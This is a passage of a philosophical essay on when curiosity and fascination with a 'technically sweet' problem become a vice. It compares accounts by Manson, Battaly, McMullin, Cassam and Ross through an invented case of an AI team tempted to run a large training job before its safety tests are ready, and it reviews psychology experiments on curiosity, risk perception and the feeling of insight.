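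The second disorder is learning from a forbidden teacher, and although the example is demons, the idea also applies without them. A historian who buys stolen letters, or a doctor who learns from experiments on prisoners, also gets knowledge from a source that others have good reason to forbid. The secular version needs an explanation of who decides which sources are forbidden, and why.

The first and fourth disorders hardly depend on religion. Anybody who believes in duties can see that a fascinating problem may distract people from them. Everyone also knows that people make mistakes when they attempt things beyond their ability, but a general rule against such attempts would discourage much worthwhile research, since people often find out what they can do only by trying. Aquinas's reason for the rule is that such people easily fall into error, so it has little force for an amateur with a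 theory about the pyramids, whose mistakes do almost no harm, and a great deal for a surgeon trying out an operation. O'Grady also finds a use for *studiositas* without "any hierarchical account of reality", defining it as the ability to stay on one line of inquiry and *curiositas* as a "scattergun approach". This suits students who chase too many topics at once, but not somebody like Frankel, who could think about only one thing.

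The philosopher Neil Manson drew partly on these sources to build a secular theory of when to refrain from seeking knowledge. Bernard's idea that people who want to know only for the sake of knowing are already at fault is the hardest for such a theory to keep. Without a God to neglect, it is hard to say what these people have done wrong, as long as they have kept their other obligations and put nobody in danger.

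## When is curiosity a vice on modern accounts?

Recent writers who call curiosity a vice blame the harm an inquiry does, an uncontrolled appetite for knowledge, restlessness, or habits that stop people from finding things out. They cannot rely on the objection that curiosity distracts people from God, because not every reader would accept it. Other writers think curiosity is a virtue.

An invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. A team at an AI company has a training method that works well on small models, and wants to try it on a model fifty times larger. The company would benefit from a better model, but the team mainly wants to see what will happen. Nobody knows whether the larger model will still follow instructions. A colleague is writing tests that should show whether it will, but they won't be ready for two months, and the team wants to start on Monday. Another group has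 asked for the same computers to study the company's existing models.

### Manson on when to hold back

Virtue epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies which traits make people good or bad inquirers. Its practitioners usually define an intellectual virtue as a trait that helps someone acquire knowledge, such as open-mindedness or perseverance. In *Epistemic Restraint and the Vice of Curiosity*, Manson (2012) calls this focus "acquisitionist" and thinks it has led them to overlook epistemic restraint, the virtue of sometimes not trying to find out.

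Philosophers before Manson had praised some forms of restraint. James Montmarquet praised the sober inquirer, who doesn't let excitement lead her to believe things without evidence, and Lorraine Code praised the prudence to avoid questions that are too hard to answer. But sobriety restrains only what people believe, and Manson objects that philosophers count both traits as virtues only because they help people know more in the end. A team with Code's prudence would cancel the large run if it expected the method to fail, but Manson wants a virtue that could lead the team to cancel a run it expected to succeed.

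Manson separates several things that can be wrong with an inquiry, one of which is the process. Tom wants to know whether a substance is poisonous, so he swallows a little and suffers terribly. He was hurt by swallowing it, not by the knowledge he gained. He would have been just as ill if he had swallowed it by accident, and he could have learned the same fact safely from a reference book. Similarly, drivers who slow down to stare at a crash add to the traffic jam and to the risk of another crash. One of them may see a dead child and be haunted for days, though he would not have been so distressed if he had read about the child in the evening paper.

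The AI team resembles Tom, because knowing what the larger model can do would hurt nobody, and the danger comes from making the model to find out. But Tom risked only himself, and he could have looked up his answer in a book, whereas the team can't look up the behaviour of a model that nobody has trained.

Curiosity can also go wrong because of its *content*, meaning what the person wants to know. Manson's main example is private facts about other people. Tom does wrong if he breaks into his neighbour's house and learns from the neighbour's diary that he has cancer, but not if he happens to see the neighbour leaving a cancer ward in distress and works it out. This has little bearing on the AI team, since a model's behaviour is not a private fact about anyone. Facts that would be dangerous in almost anyone's hands, such as how to make a plague, are a closer comparison, but Manson says little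 about them beyond remarking that people should be aware of how others might use what they learn.

*Purpose* matters too. Brad and Tina both want to know whether a substance causes pain when swallowed, and neither harms anyone in the research. Brad works for a brutal security service and wants a way to torture prisoners without leaving evidence. Tina hopes the substance will help cure bowel cancer and is worried about side effects. Manson thinks only Brad shows a moral failing. The AI team's purpose is neither wicked nor especially kind. Bernard of Clairvaux would have condemned the team for that, but Manson does not treat wanting to know as a bad purpose.

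An inquiry also has an *opportunity cost*. In another example, Tom means to raise money for a children's hospital in Malawi but never does, because he spends his spare time on social networks finding out what his friends are doing. Manson does not object to people enjoying the same gossip when they have nothing better to do. For the AI team, the opportunity cost is whatever the other group would have learned with the computers, which might well have been more useful.

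Finally, curiosity can be a vice because of its *social context*. A man called Tony questions a grieving father about the value of a porcelain figurine at the funeral of the father's young daughter. Later, in a crowded restaurant, he asks a friend how her trial for theft went, and so tells everybody at the table that she had one. A large training run can also give information away. If competitors hear of it, they learn that somebody thinks the method is worth a great deal of money, and they may hurry to try it themselves.

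#### The weight of "needlessly"

For a dangerous experiment, the most important part of restraint is what Manson calls epistemic caution, which means not *needlessly* putting oneself or others at risk by trying to find something out. Whether a risk is needless depends mostly on whether the knowledge is worth it. Manson mentions the film hero who breaks into an office to get evidence of a terrorist plot and is captured and tortured. The audience thinks he is brave rather than reckless because the evidence was worth the risk. Manson has no formula for when knowledge is worth a risk and leaves that to practical wisdom.

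A risk can be needless because the knowledge isn't worth it, or because there was a safer way to get the knowledge. The AI team might show that the knowledge is worth the risk, since a better model could help with medicine or help people learn how to make later models safer. But the team would still have to explain why it wants to start on Monday, when it could wait two months for the tests and answer the same question at less risk. It could reply that a careless competitor might get there first. That would be a serious reason, but a team with no curiosity could give it too.

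Manson also contrasts two groups of scientists who put other people in danger. The discoverers of ionising radiation exposed people working in or near their laboratories to a risk that nobody knew about. The scientists of Unit 731, a Japanese military unit, deliberately tested plague and anthrax on Chinese civilians during the Second World War. The AI team falls between them. It does not want to harm anybody and does not know that the model is dangerous, but unlike the radiation scientists, it knows that the model might be.

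Manson's test applies equally to people who aren't curious. A team that started on Monday to earn a bonus would take the same needless risk. So Manson can explain what is wrong with starting on Monday, but blaming a curious team's fascination requires an account of the desire itself.

### Battaly on greed for knowledge

Heather Battaly (2010), in *Epistemic Self-Indulgence*, offers one. Like Aquinas, she borrows from Aristotle's treatment of temperance, the virtue of people who enjoy bodily pleasures such as food and drink in the right way. Aristotle's self-indulgent person enjoys them in the wrong way, and Battaly argues that people can be self-indulgent about knowledge too. She thinks that they are so only if at least one of these is true:

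- They desire, consume and enjoy inappropriate objects of knowledge as well as appropriate ones.
- They desire, consume and enjoy knowledge at inappropriate times as well as appropriate ones.
- They desire and enjoy knowledge too often or too strongly, or consume too much of it.

She adds that philosophers are likely candidates, especially sceptics.

The AI team's object of curiosity is probably acceptable, because what a larger model can do is a good thing to want to know. The team fails on timing if Monday is the wrong time to find out. Whether it wants the knowledge too strongly is harder to judge. A person's health gives a rough idea of how much food is too much, but knowledge has no equally obvious limit. One could say that the team wants the result too strongly if it would take a needless risk to get it, but then Battaly's test would depend on Manson's.

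Her account does distinguish fascination from other motives, because self-indulgence requires enjoyment. The team that only wanted the bonus, and found the results boring, would not be self-indulgent. As with any vice, though, one impatient act would not make the curious team self-indulgent.

Battaly's (2011) introduction to the collection *Virtue and Vice, Moral and Epistemic* distinguishes vice from weakness of will. Vicious people, she writes, feel no conflict, because they think that what they are doing is good. Suppose one member of the team lies awake on Sunday night thinking they ought to wait for the tests, and starts the run anyway. Another member sleeps well and sees no reason to wait. Only the second could have the vice in Battaly's sense.

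In *Epistemic Temperance*, Paul Bloomfield (2019) uses a similar name for a different failing. He calls people epistemically intemperate when their desires improperly influence their thinking, as in self-deception, racial prejudice, and noticing only evidence for what they already believe. Battaly's self-indulgent researcher might see the danger accurately, but Bloomfield's intemperate researcher would want so much to go ahead that they would dismiss a worrying result from a small model as a fluke. Experiments can test whether curiosity produces this kind of distortion.

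### McMullin and Heidegger on restlessness

Irene McMullin (2025), in *Curiouser and Curiouser*, finds a different fault in curiosity by interpreting the philosopher Martin Heidegger's attack on it in *Being and Time*. The German word for curiosity, *Neugier*, means a craving for the new. Heidegger's curious people want to have seen things, but they move on to the next thing before they understand the last, and none of it really matters to them. McMullin thinks the novelties serve to distract them from themselves. While they are entertained, they can forget that their time is limited and that they have to answer for what they do with it.

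McMullin traces vicious curiosity to impatience, arrogance and fear. She thinks people with patience, humility and courage can turn the desire to know into a virtue. Patient inquirers commit to a question and let their understanding develop slowly.

On this account, the best evidence about the AI team is what its members do after the run. They have the patience McMullin recommends if they spend the next year working out why the larger model behaves as it does. If they instead glance at the scores and start planning a model fifty times larger again, they are curious in Heidegger's sense, which would be a flaw even if every run were safe.

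McMullin also gives a reason to distrust the phrase "see what will happen", which people normally use about things they only watch. Heidegger thought modern scientists do much to determine how things can show up in their research, then describe themselves as simply finding what was there. McMullin thinks curious people do something similar in their own lives, treating the world as a show and overlooking their part in producing it. If the AI team talks about its run as though it were waiting for an eclipse, it forgets that the model will exist only because the team made it.

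Heidegger's curious people flit from one novelty to another, whereas scientists at Los Alamos such as Feynman and Wilson worked on a single project for years. People absorbed in a technically sweet problem are often persistent, and more persistence would not have led these scientists to ask whether they should stop.

### Cassam on vices that obstruct knowledge

The philosopher Quassim Cassam judges a trait by its effect on people's knowledge. He told Richard Marshall, in *Vices of the Mind*, that an epistemic vice is an intellectual failing that "systematically obstructs the gaining, keeping or sharing of knowledge", and for which people can fairly blame or criticise the person who has it. "Systematically" does not mean "always", so a vice might occasionally help somebody learn something. These vices can be character traits, such as closed-mindedness, ways of thinking, such as wishful thinking,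 or attitudes, such as not caring whether there is any basis for what you say. Cassam blames closed-mindedness for Israeli intelligence analysts' failure in 1973 to heed compelling evidence that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. In a review of his book, Tanesini also mentions the gullibility of a journalist who believed that he had acquired Hitler's diaries.

Curiosity seems an unlikely addition to this list, since curious people usually end up knowing more. Even Brad, who is looking for a better way to torture people, adds to human knowledge. Cassam separates epistemic failings from moral ones, so he could call Brad's vice moral.

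If the AI team starts on Monday, it will learn something, but it will put off learning whether the model is dangerous. A team that always puts this off has a habit that keeps it from knowing something important. On Cassam's account, this habit would be the vice, and curiosity would at most be its cause. Cassam also thinks that some vices are "stealthy", meaning that the vice itself keeps people from noticing they have it. Postponement could easily be stealthy, because a team that never tests for danger will not find the results that would have shown it was wrong to skip the tests.

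*Against Obstructivism*, a paper in the journal *Episteme*, raises two objections to this approach, which Cassam calls obstructivism. The first is that a vice need not obstruct knowledge, because some vices can show themselves passively. An example might be an AI researcher who did not care whether the model was dangerous, but whose colleagues ran the safety tests anyway. The second is that a trait can obstruct knowledge without being blameworthy, if it is a virtue that has not yet matured. A new graduate on the team might forget the tests out of enthusiasm, and learn better within a year. The paper recommends judging intellectual vices by people's motives instead.

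Battaly thinks that there are two good concepts of virtue, one based on reliably achieving good ends and the other on having good motives, and that arguing over which is the real one gets nowhere. If the same holds for vice, the AI team could be vicious in one sense but not in the other. Philosophers also have no agreed list of vices that would show whether curiosity is one. Cassam (2017), in *Vice Ontology*, calls this lack one of the frustrations of the field.

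### The case for curiosity as a virtue

McMullin acknowledges that most philosophers who write about curiosity today regard it as a virtue. Lani Watson (2022), in *The Role of Curiosity in Successful Collaboration*, describes the virtuously curious person as someone whose character leads her to seek worthwhile knowledge, or something like it, that she lacks or believes she lacks. Others give curiosity a special place among the virtues because it gets inquiry started. Open-mindedness, for example, would be of little use to someone who never wondered about anything. Watson reports that Jason Baehr classes curiosity under "initial motivation" and that Nenad Miščević calls it the mainspring of motivation.

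Watson's evidence comes mostly from education. Psychologists have found that students who are interested in a subject for its own sake tend to persist longer and do better, and that rewards such as gold stars can weaken this interest. She infers that a research team that worked only for money or reputation might lose motivation when the rewards stopped, while a curious team would keep going. She also thinks that shared curiosity coordinates people, much as wanting to win a match coordinates a football team.

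Applying findings about students to professional researchers is a guess, though a reasonable one. The larger problem is that all this evidence is about how well curiosity helps people find things out, and Manson never denied that it does. He could even use the evidence to support his own view. If curiosity makes a team persist and work toward the same goal, it will also do so when the team ought to stop, and a team whose members all want the same answer may have nobody who wants to ask a different question.

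Lewis Ross, in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, is more demanding. He agrees that simply being curious a lot is not a virtue, and requires virtuous curiosity to be:

- *Discerning.* It aims at significant questions. An obsession with football transfers does not show intellectual virtue, but the same interest in a fundamental question of science does.
- *Exacting.* It is hard to satisfy, but not impossible. Someone who wonders why Germany had hyperinflation in the early 1920s should want a better answer than "bad economic policies", and someone who wants to build a perpetual motion machine should eventually give up.
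- *Timely.* It does not interfere with other valuable inquiry, as when an academic is so taken with new ideas that no project ever gets finished.

Ross also thinks virtuous curiosity requires the right motive. He imagines a scientist called Clement who investigates all the right questions because he wants to outdo his rivals. When an opponent solves a puzzle, Clement feels bitter regret and takes no pleasure in learning the answer. Ross thinks Clement's curiosity is real but not virtuous, because Clement does not value knowledge for its own sake.

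The AI team does well by these standards. How a training method behaves at a larger scale is a significant question, and the team doesn't know the answer. If its members stay to understand the result, their curiosity is exacting. It may fall short on timeliness if the other group's study of existing models is more valuable. But on Ross's account, wanting to see what will happen makes their curiosity admirable, even though it sounded like the incriminating part of the story. A team that wanted only a more profitable model would do worse.

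Manson and Ross can both be right about the team, because they are judging different things. Ross asks whether its members are good inquirers, and Manson asks whether a good person would make this inquiry on Monday. Ross leaves open whether curiosity that spoils someone's personal relationships is an intellectual fault or only a moral one. Jordan Stewart-Rozema (2019), in *Careful Curiosity*, finds that writers have usually praised curiosity for its contribution to knowledge and attacked it on moral grounds. She thinks it can also be a moral virtue, because it can help people care for one another, though she accepts that vicious forms exist.

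Reckless curiosity isn't virtuous curiosity by definition, so defenders could reply that it doesn't count against them. But the definition doesn't show how often very curious people are reckless. The definitions also leave a gap. Watson requires that the knowledge be worthwhile, but the burden of finding out something worthwhile can still be too great, especially when it falls on other people.

The team may also lack virtue even if every member is virtuous. Marcelo Cabral argues that some intellectual virtues belong to communities and depend on the quality of the relations among their members. If everyone on the AI team assumes that somebody else has asked whether Monday is too soon, the fault is in how they work together, and examining each member's character would not reveal it.

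### Does a sweet problem arouse curiosity at all?

So far the AI team has wanted to know something, but "technically sweet" may describe a desire to make something. When Oppenheimer saw the hydrogen bomb design of 1951, he thought it was bound to succeed sooner or later, so he can't have wanted to build it mainly to find out whether it would work. A programmer who thinks of a neat solution usually wants to write the program, and would not be satisfied just to hear that it would work.

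Ross distinguishes curiosity from merely wanting an answer. If your boss asks how many reams of paper are in the cupboard, you want to find out, but you aren't curious about it. He also describes curiosity as directed at something, often a question, and satisfied by getting the information. This suggests a way to tell an AI team's curiosity about a run from its desire to build the model. Suppose another company, which the team trusts completely, publishes the full results of exactly the same run. If the team were only curious, it would read the results and cancel its own run, perhaps with some regret. If it wanted to build the model, it would want to build it as much as before. A failed run would also separate the two desires, since curious people can be delighted by an interesting failure.

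At Los Alamos, some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they wanted to know whether the theoretical predictions would come true, and they could have learned that from somebody else's test. Frank Oppenheimer remembered others who were anxious to make the bomb work, and reading about another country's success would not have satisfied them.

The distinction is not always sharp, because people also build things to understand them. McMullin describes an ancient Greek idea, which Heidegger discusses, that only the maker of a thing truly knows it, because the maker had the design in mind before the thing existed. This is plausible for a carpenter and a table, but much less so for the AI team, which could train the model successfully and still not know what it would do. The team would still have a lot to be curious about after finishing the model, so curiosity may play a larger part in AI research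 than it did in designing bombs.

There may also be a third desire. *Aestheticizing Epistemology* (2025), drawing on Plato, argues that passionate love can be a way of inquiring, with beauty as its proper object. Such love aims at understanding rather than at knowing that something is the case. The paper warns that this love is dangerous and that pursuing the wrong object can have devastating consequences. A researcher might feel this way about a beautiful training method. Neither another company's results nor a finished product would satisfy her, because she wants to keep exploring the method.

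Suppose, though, that the members of the AI team simply want to make the method work on a large model, and don't much care what they learn. Each account then gives a different verdict:

- *Manson.* Epistemic restraint concerns attempts to find things out, so strictly speaking it no longer applies. But it is just as wrong to put people at risk needlessly while building something, and the team does so by starting on Monday.
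- *Battaly.* Her self-indulgent people enjoy knowledge, and these people enjoy making things. They could do it at the wrong time or want it too strongly, which would be a vice of the same shape, but somebody would have to work out what counts as too much.
- *McMullin.* A team that works on one model until it is finished does not have Heidegger's restless curiosity. It might have a different fault. McMullin contrasts makers, who have the finished product in view from the start, with practically wise people, who keep responding as circumstances change. Feynman, who did not reconsider his work when Germany was defeated, behaved like one of the makers.
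- *Cassam.* His charge could become stronger. A curious team might be pleased to discover that the model misbehaves, because that would be interesting. A team that only wants the model to work has a reason not to look, and a temptation to wishful thinking.
- *Watson and Ross.* The team loses its best defence, because it no longer wants knowledge for its own sake. Ross compares people who want to understand the natural world with a geologist who studies it to get a job with an oil company, and the team is now in the geologist's position. He allows that most people have mixed motives and are virtuous only to the extent that they value knowledge itself, so a team that wanted both to build the model and to understand it would deserve some of the credit.

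## Can fascination distort a judgment of risk?

Philosophers can explain what would be wrong with a researcher who let fascination overrule her judgment, but we need experiments to find out whether this happens. Psychologists have found that people will accept a small harm to satisfy an idle curiosity, and that people who think well of a technology tend to think it safer. The evidence that curiosity itself lowers people's estimates of danger is weaker, and one direct test found no such effect.

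### Two researchers and a 5% limit

An experiment would have to detect the difference between Ruth and Nadia, two hypothetical colleagues on an AI project that both find enthralling. When they joined, each said she would stop if the chance of a catastrophe were above 5%. The evidence they both have supports an estimate of 10%. Ruth estimates 10% and keeps working. Nadia also began at 10%, but her estimate has fallen to 4%, and she keeps working too.

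Ruth's estimate of the risk is twice her limit, so she thinks she should not do the work, but her fascination overrides that judgment and she continues. Nadia's fascination has distorted the estimate itself. Her figure of 4% is too low, but it is below her limit, so by her own rule she is right to continue and she feels no conflict. If she searched her conscience, she would find nothing wrong and would probably feel reassured.

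If Ruth has no other good reason to stay, an interviewer could detect her problem by asking for her two numbers. Nadia would answer 4% and 5%, just as she would if the evidence supported 4%, so the interviewer would need an outsider's estimate or a record of what she thought when she joined to detect her mistake.

The old record is not enough by itself, because people should change their minds when they learn something. But the interviewer can use it to work out how strong Nadia's new evidence would have to be. Moving from a 10% chance to a 4% chance means moving from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 1 to 24. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, this takes evidence that is about 2.7 times (24 divided by 9) as likely if the project is safe as if it is dangerous. A good set of reassuring tests might be that strong. If Nadia can name the tests, she may be right and the outsiders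 out of date. If she can only say that she understands the system better and feels more comfortable with it, the interviewer has reason to worry.

Ruth could also end her discomfort without changing her estimate, by deciding that her limit had been 15% all along. The change would be visible only if she had written down her limit beforehand.

### Paying to find out

The best-known experiments on the pull of curiosity are in Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan's *The Pandora Effect* (2016). In one, students who thought they were waiting for a study to begin could pass the time by clicking ten pens, supposedly left over from an earlier study. Some of the pens gave an electric shock. For half of the students, red stickers marked the five pens that would shock them and green stickers marked the five that would not. The other half had ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some would shock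 them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, the 54 students clicked about five pens each if the stickers were yellow, and about three if they knew what each pen would do.

This could mean that the students wanted to try one pen of each kind, which takes more clicks if the pens look the same. Hsee and Ruan dealt with this in a second study by giving every participant ten pens of each colour, as the psychologist Cindi May explains in Scientific American's *Why People Try Repulsive Things*. Anyone who wanted to sample both kinds could do so by clicking one red pen and one green pen. Participants clicked 42% of the yellow pens and 14% of the others.

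In the first study, students who knew which pens were live clicked an average of about two live red pens and only one harmless green one, so the shock evidently attracted some of them more than it deterred them. Uncertainty made students click many more pens, but if half of the yellow pens were live, those who could not tell them apart got only about two and a half shocks each, against two for those who could.

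The later studies avoid this problem, because hardly anyone likes the sound of fingernails on a chalkboard. Participants saw 48 buttons on a screen. Some were certain to play the nails, some were certain to play running water, and some, marked with a question mark, were equally likely to play either. People clicked about 39 buttons when most were question marks and about 28 when most had clear labels. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

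Yagi, FitzGibbon and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty drives exploration of negative information across younger and older adults*, found a similar pattern with pictures. In the first study, 35 Japanese undergraduates decided 100 times whether to uncover a hidden photograph of an animal. The label either named the animal or gave only a hint, such as "something like (but not) a mosquito". Participants uncovered 47% of the unpleasant pictures when they had only the hint, and 32% when the label named the animal. For neutral animals, the hint made almost no difference (89% against 87%). People mostly avoided the unpleasant pictures, but less so when they didn't know exactly what they would see.

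Yagi and colleagues also measured the students' curiosity with questionnaires, and the scores did not predict who would look at the unpleasant pictures. With only 35 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. But across all four of their studies, with 407 participants, older adults described themselves as less curious than younger adults did, and uncertainty still drew them to unpleasant pictures in the same way. This makes it hard to explain such behaviour by a vice, since a vice is a settled trait. It seems more likely that unanswered questions attract nearly everybody, or that the questionnaires measure the wrong thing.

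#### Whether anyone's judgment lost

These participants seem like Ruth, because they knew something unpleasant might happen and went ahead. But Ruth thinks she ought to stop, and nobody asked the students whether they thought they ought to leave the pens alone. A bored student may decide that having something to do is worth a small shock, in which case she is acting on her judgment.

In Hsee and Ruan's study of insect pictures, participants who had to predict how they would feel about their choice before making it uncovered fewer pictures than the others and felt happier. If the others had already decided that looking was a bad idea, and curiosity had overpowered them, a reminder of the consequences should have made little difference. That it helped suggests they had not thought about how they would feel. Hsee and Ruan write that curious people "do not always perform consequentialist cost-benefit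 analyses". This is closer to postponing a judgment than to overriding one, and it is easy to remedy by asking people to predict how they will feel.

Another set of experiments supports a similar reading. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, participants were asked to entertain themselves with their thoughts while they had a device that could shock them. A large majority tried all four types of shock. Many said they had been curious, for instance about how two of the shocks differed, or had not trusted the set-up. Fewer people shocked themselves when they could sample each intensity beforehand, perhaps because they had less left to discover. If so, letting people satisfy their curiosity safely first may weaken its pull later.

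### Curiosity as an appetite

Aquinas compared the desire for knowledge to the desire for food. Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) tested both desires in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. They showed 32 volunteers, who had not eaten for at least two hours, 45 short films of magic tricks and 45 pictures of food. After each one, the volunteers rated from 1 to 7 how much they wanted to know the secret or eat the food. They then saw a wheel of fortune showing their chance of winning, from one in six to five in six, and decided whether to gamble. If they won, they might get the secret or the food at the end of the session, but if they lost, they might get a longer electric shock. They wore electrodes throughout, and the researchers had already found the strongest shock each volunteer would call uncomfortable but not painful.

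The volunteers gambled less when a shock was more likely and more when they wanted the prize more. In Lau and colleagues' statistical model, one extra unit of desire multiplied the odds of gambling by about 2.1 and one extra unit of risk multiplied them by about 0.46, so the two nearly cancelled out. Curiosity about magic tricks affected their gambling as much as hunger did. Lau and colleagues found the same basic pattern with 29 new volunteers, and again with 61 people in a brain scanner, about half of whom saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks. In the scanner, food had a stronger effect than curiosity, possibly because people got hungrier during the long preparations.

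Both kinds of desire were also associated with more activity in the striatum, part of the brain's reward system, when people accepted a gamble. Lau and colleagues think this fits the theory of incentive salience, in which a cue such as the smell of food can trigger a strong "wanting" that does not depend on how much the person expects the thing to be worth. Dolan (2026), in *Neuroscientists identify brain regions that drive curiosity for what might have been*, describes a newer study linking the same reward system to people's urge to learn how their rejected options would have turned out, even when the answer hurts. If curiosity works like this, a scientist could feel driven towards an answer she does not think is worth pursuing. But the scans can't establish this, because the striatum has several functions, as Lau and colleagues acknowledge.

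Taking these gambles can be sensible. Someone who would risk a shock for her favourite chocolate but not for a plain salad is weighing how much she wants the food against the risk of a shock, and someone who would take that risk only for the most baffling trick is doing the same. To show that curiosity overrides judgment, an experimenter would have to ask people whether each gamble was worth taking and find that they took ones they had just called foolish.

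### Did the curious misjudge the odds?

The volunteers might have gambled more when they were curious because they thought they were more likely to win. Lau and colleagues ran their second experiment, with the 29 new volunteers, to test this possibility. After each trick or picture, the volunteers looked at the wheel and estimated their chance of winning before they decided whether to gamble.

Participants' estimates of the danger followed the wheel closely and did not depend detectably on how curious they were. For the magic tricks, the data were about 175 times more probable under a model that ignored curiosity than under one that included it. The same people still gambled more when they were more curious, so curiosity changed their willingness to take the risk but not their judgment of it.

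This is the most direct evidence on distortion, and it is somewhat reassuring. But the volunteers could see the odds, and a person looking at a wheel that is one-third red would find it hard to persuade herself that it is one-tenth red. Nadia has to estimate a probability from test results, analogies, colleagues' opinions and guesses about systems that do not exist yet, and she could slightly bias her reading of any of these without noticing.

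### Liking a technology and fearing it

Feelings do seem to affect how people judge risk. Psychologists had often noticed that people who think an activity is highly beneficial also think it is fairly safe, while people who think it is dangerous see little good in it. This is strange, because dangerous technologies tend to survive only if they are useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues proposed in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000) that people judge both how risky and how useful something is by whether they like it. "Affect" here means a quick sense that a thing is good or bad, which people may have without being conscious of it, according to Slovic, Finucane and colleagues in *The affect heuristic* (2007).

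Finucane and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. First, they made people judge quickly, so that they would analyse less and rely more on feeling, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit grew stronger. Second, they changed people's beliefs about a technology's risks or benefits. People who came to think it more beneficial judged it less risky, and people who came to think it riskier judged it less beneficial. A larger replication, *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, found the same strong inverse relationship across three technologies, but did not reproduce every detail of the original results.

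The link between risk and benefit judgments appears to be much weaker in individuals than in group averages. A correlation of −1 would mean that the two judgments were perfectly opposed, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. The replication gives the original result as −0.74, with a margin of error from −0.92 to −0.30. About a dozen pairs of numbers would produce a margin that wide, so the figure probably compares averages for whole groups, which hide most of the disagreement between individuals. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* reports that Finucane and colleagues found an average correlation of only −0.12 across many activities. In its own survey, people who saw more benefit in unlawful file-sharing thought it slightly less risky, with correlations of −0.15 for music and −0.20 for e-books. Benefit judgments accounted for between 2% and 4% of the differences in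 how risky people thought it was.

Suppose a researcher's feelings about her project affect her judgment of its risk about that strongly. At a correlation of −0.20, someone whose view of the benefits is one standard deviation (a usual measure of spread) above average tends to put the risk one-fifth of a standard deviation below average. A bias that weak matters most to people who are already close to their limit. It could easily change the decision of a researcher whose evidence supported 6% and whose limit was 5%, but it would probably not move Nadia from 10% to 4%.

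Liking a technology is also different from being fascinated by it. Participants in these studies judged technologies that other people had built, and they could like one because it was useful without finding its design interesting. A person can be fascinated by something they dislike. Oppenheimer thought the 1951 hydrogen bomb design technically sweet, but in 1954 he still believed the world would have been safer without the bomb. If the affect heuristic had simply followed his pleasure in the design, he should have come to think the bomb less dangerous.

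The heuristic fits better where researchers expect their work to do a great deal of good. Someone who joined an AI company to cure diseases has a strong reason to feel warmly towards its models, and if the heuristic holds, that warmth should also make the models seem safer. But some of the people who promise the most from AI also warn the loudest about it, which is hard to explain if one feeling produces their judgments of both benefit and risk.

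### The feeling that it all fits

Douglas described technical sweetness as the moment when the pieces of a puzzle fit together. Psychologists study something very similar, the "aha" moment, which *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* defines as a sudden feeling of pleasure and certainty that comes with a new idea. The feeling could accompany belief without causing it, or it could itself make people believe things.

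In 2020, Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues gave people statements to judge, together with an anagram to solve. People rated a statement as truer when they had solved its anagram, especially if the solution came with an aha moment, even though solving an anagram is no evidence about whether a statement is true. This held even for false statements. Later work extended the finding from factual claims to broad beliefs about the world, which are harder to check.

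Trusting an aha moment is often sensible. *The Aha! Glow* reviews studies in which people solved anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks, and solutions that came with a flash of insight were more likely to be correct than those worked out step by step. The paper itself focuses on open-ended tasks with no single right answer, where the feeling can bias people's opinion of how good their ideas are. Even on puzzles, an aha doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people who had been thinking about related words saw anagrams that looked like one of those words but had a different solution, and most of their aha moments were wrong. The false insights felt weaker than true ones, so a careful person might have had some warning.

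These findings suggest how a technically sweet idea could distort a judgment of risk. A researcher who suddenly sees how to make a training method work is probably right to feel confident that it will work. But if she considers whether the resulting model will be easy to control while she still feels that way, she may become more confident about control than is justified. Nobody in the anagram studies was judging a danger, so this is a guess about how Nadia's estimate might shift, but it would explain how she could be an excellent engineer and still get the risk wrong.

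### When clarity ends an inquiry

In *The seductions of clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen thinks the feeling of understanding both makes ideas seem true and helps people decide when they have thought enough about a question. Nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly, so Nguyen suggests that people treat confusion as a signal to keep going and clarity as a signal that it is safe to stop. These signals are useful but imperfect, since people can feel that they understand something when they do not.

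According to Nguyen, the feeling has two parts. One is the pleasure of the moment when scattered facts fall into place. The other lasts longer and comes from being able to explain new things quickly and easily. When an idea provides both, people tend to stop inquiring before they have found its flaws. Nguyen's main examples are conspiracy theories, which can explain any event, and the numerical scores institutions use to measure things such as a country's quality of life. Both can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. For example, an office may adopt a score because it needs an easy way to keep records, and people then treat the score as though it settled the question.

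Nguyen cites experiments on mental ease, which found that people are more likely to believe something if it is familiar or printed in a legible typeface. These studies support his claim only indirectly, and he calls it a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. He also limits it to everyday decisions. Scientists working over generations can check their ideas by testing predictions, which is a much better guide than how clear an idea feels.

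That exception protects technical judgments better than judgments about danger. Nguyen points out that bridge-builders find out their theory is wrong when their bridges fall down, while people with mistaken moral views get no such plain correction. An AI researcher will see a bad training method in the model's scores by the end of the week, but she may not learn that she was wrong about the model's safety until there is an accident. Until then, the feeling of clarity can keep her from questioning her belief. The same can happen with a number like Nadia's 4%. Once she has written it down, it looks like the result of an inquiry, and she may not ask where it came from.

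Nguyen argues that being taken in like this need not be a failing of character. Cassam blames a conspiracy theorist's gullibility, but Nguyen thinks that people with limited time need such shortcuts, and that some ideas and institutions exploit this need. By that standard, Nadia has an ordinary human weakness and works in a place that exploits it. That gives us less reason to call her vicious and more reason to change the workplace.

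### Questions that people put off

When a question seems clear, it may drop below whatever is still confusing and stay there for a long time without being settled for good. That would explain why researchers postpone questions about danger. A researcher who is stuck on a technical problem feels a nagging urge to keep working on it, but she feels no such urge about a question about danger that seemed clear enough when she took the job. Feynman's account of Los Alamos sounds like this, because he had decided why to build the bomb before he started and thought no more about it.

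There is little experimental support for this. The closest evidence is the insect study, in which people looked less once they had to predict their feelings, but it involved a delay of only a few seconds. Nguyen mentions Christopher Chabris and Daniel Simons's experiment, in which half the people doing a simple counting task failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the room. This shows that people can miss something extraordinary while their attention is elsewhere, but counting is not fascinating. If a dull task can have this effect, what matters is being busy, and a bored researcher with a deadline might miss a danger just as easily as an enthralled one.

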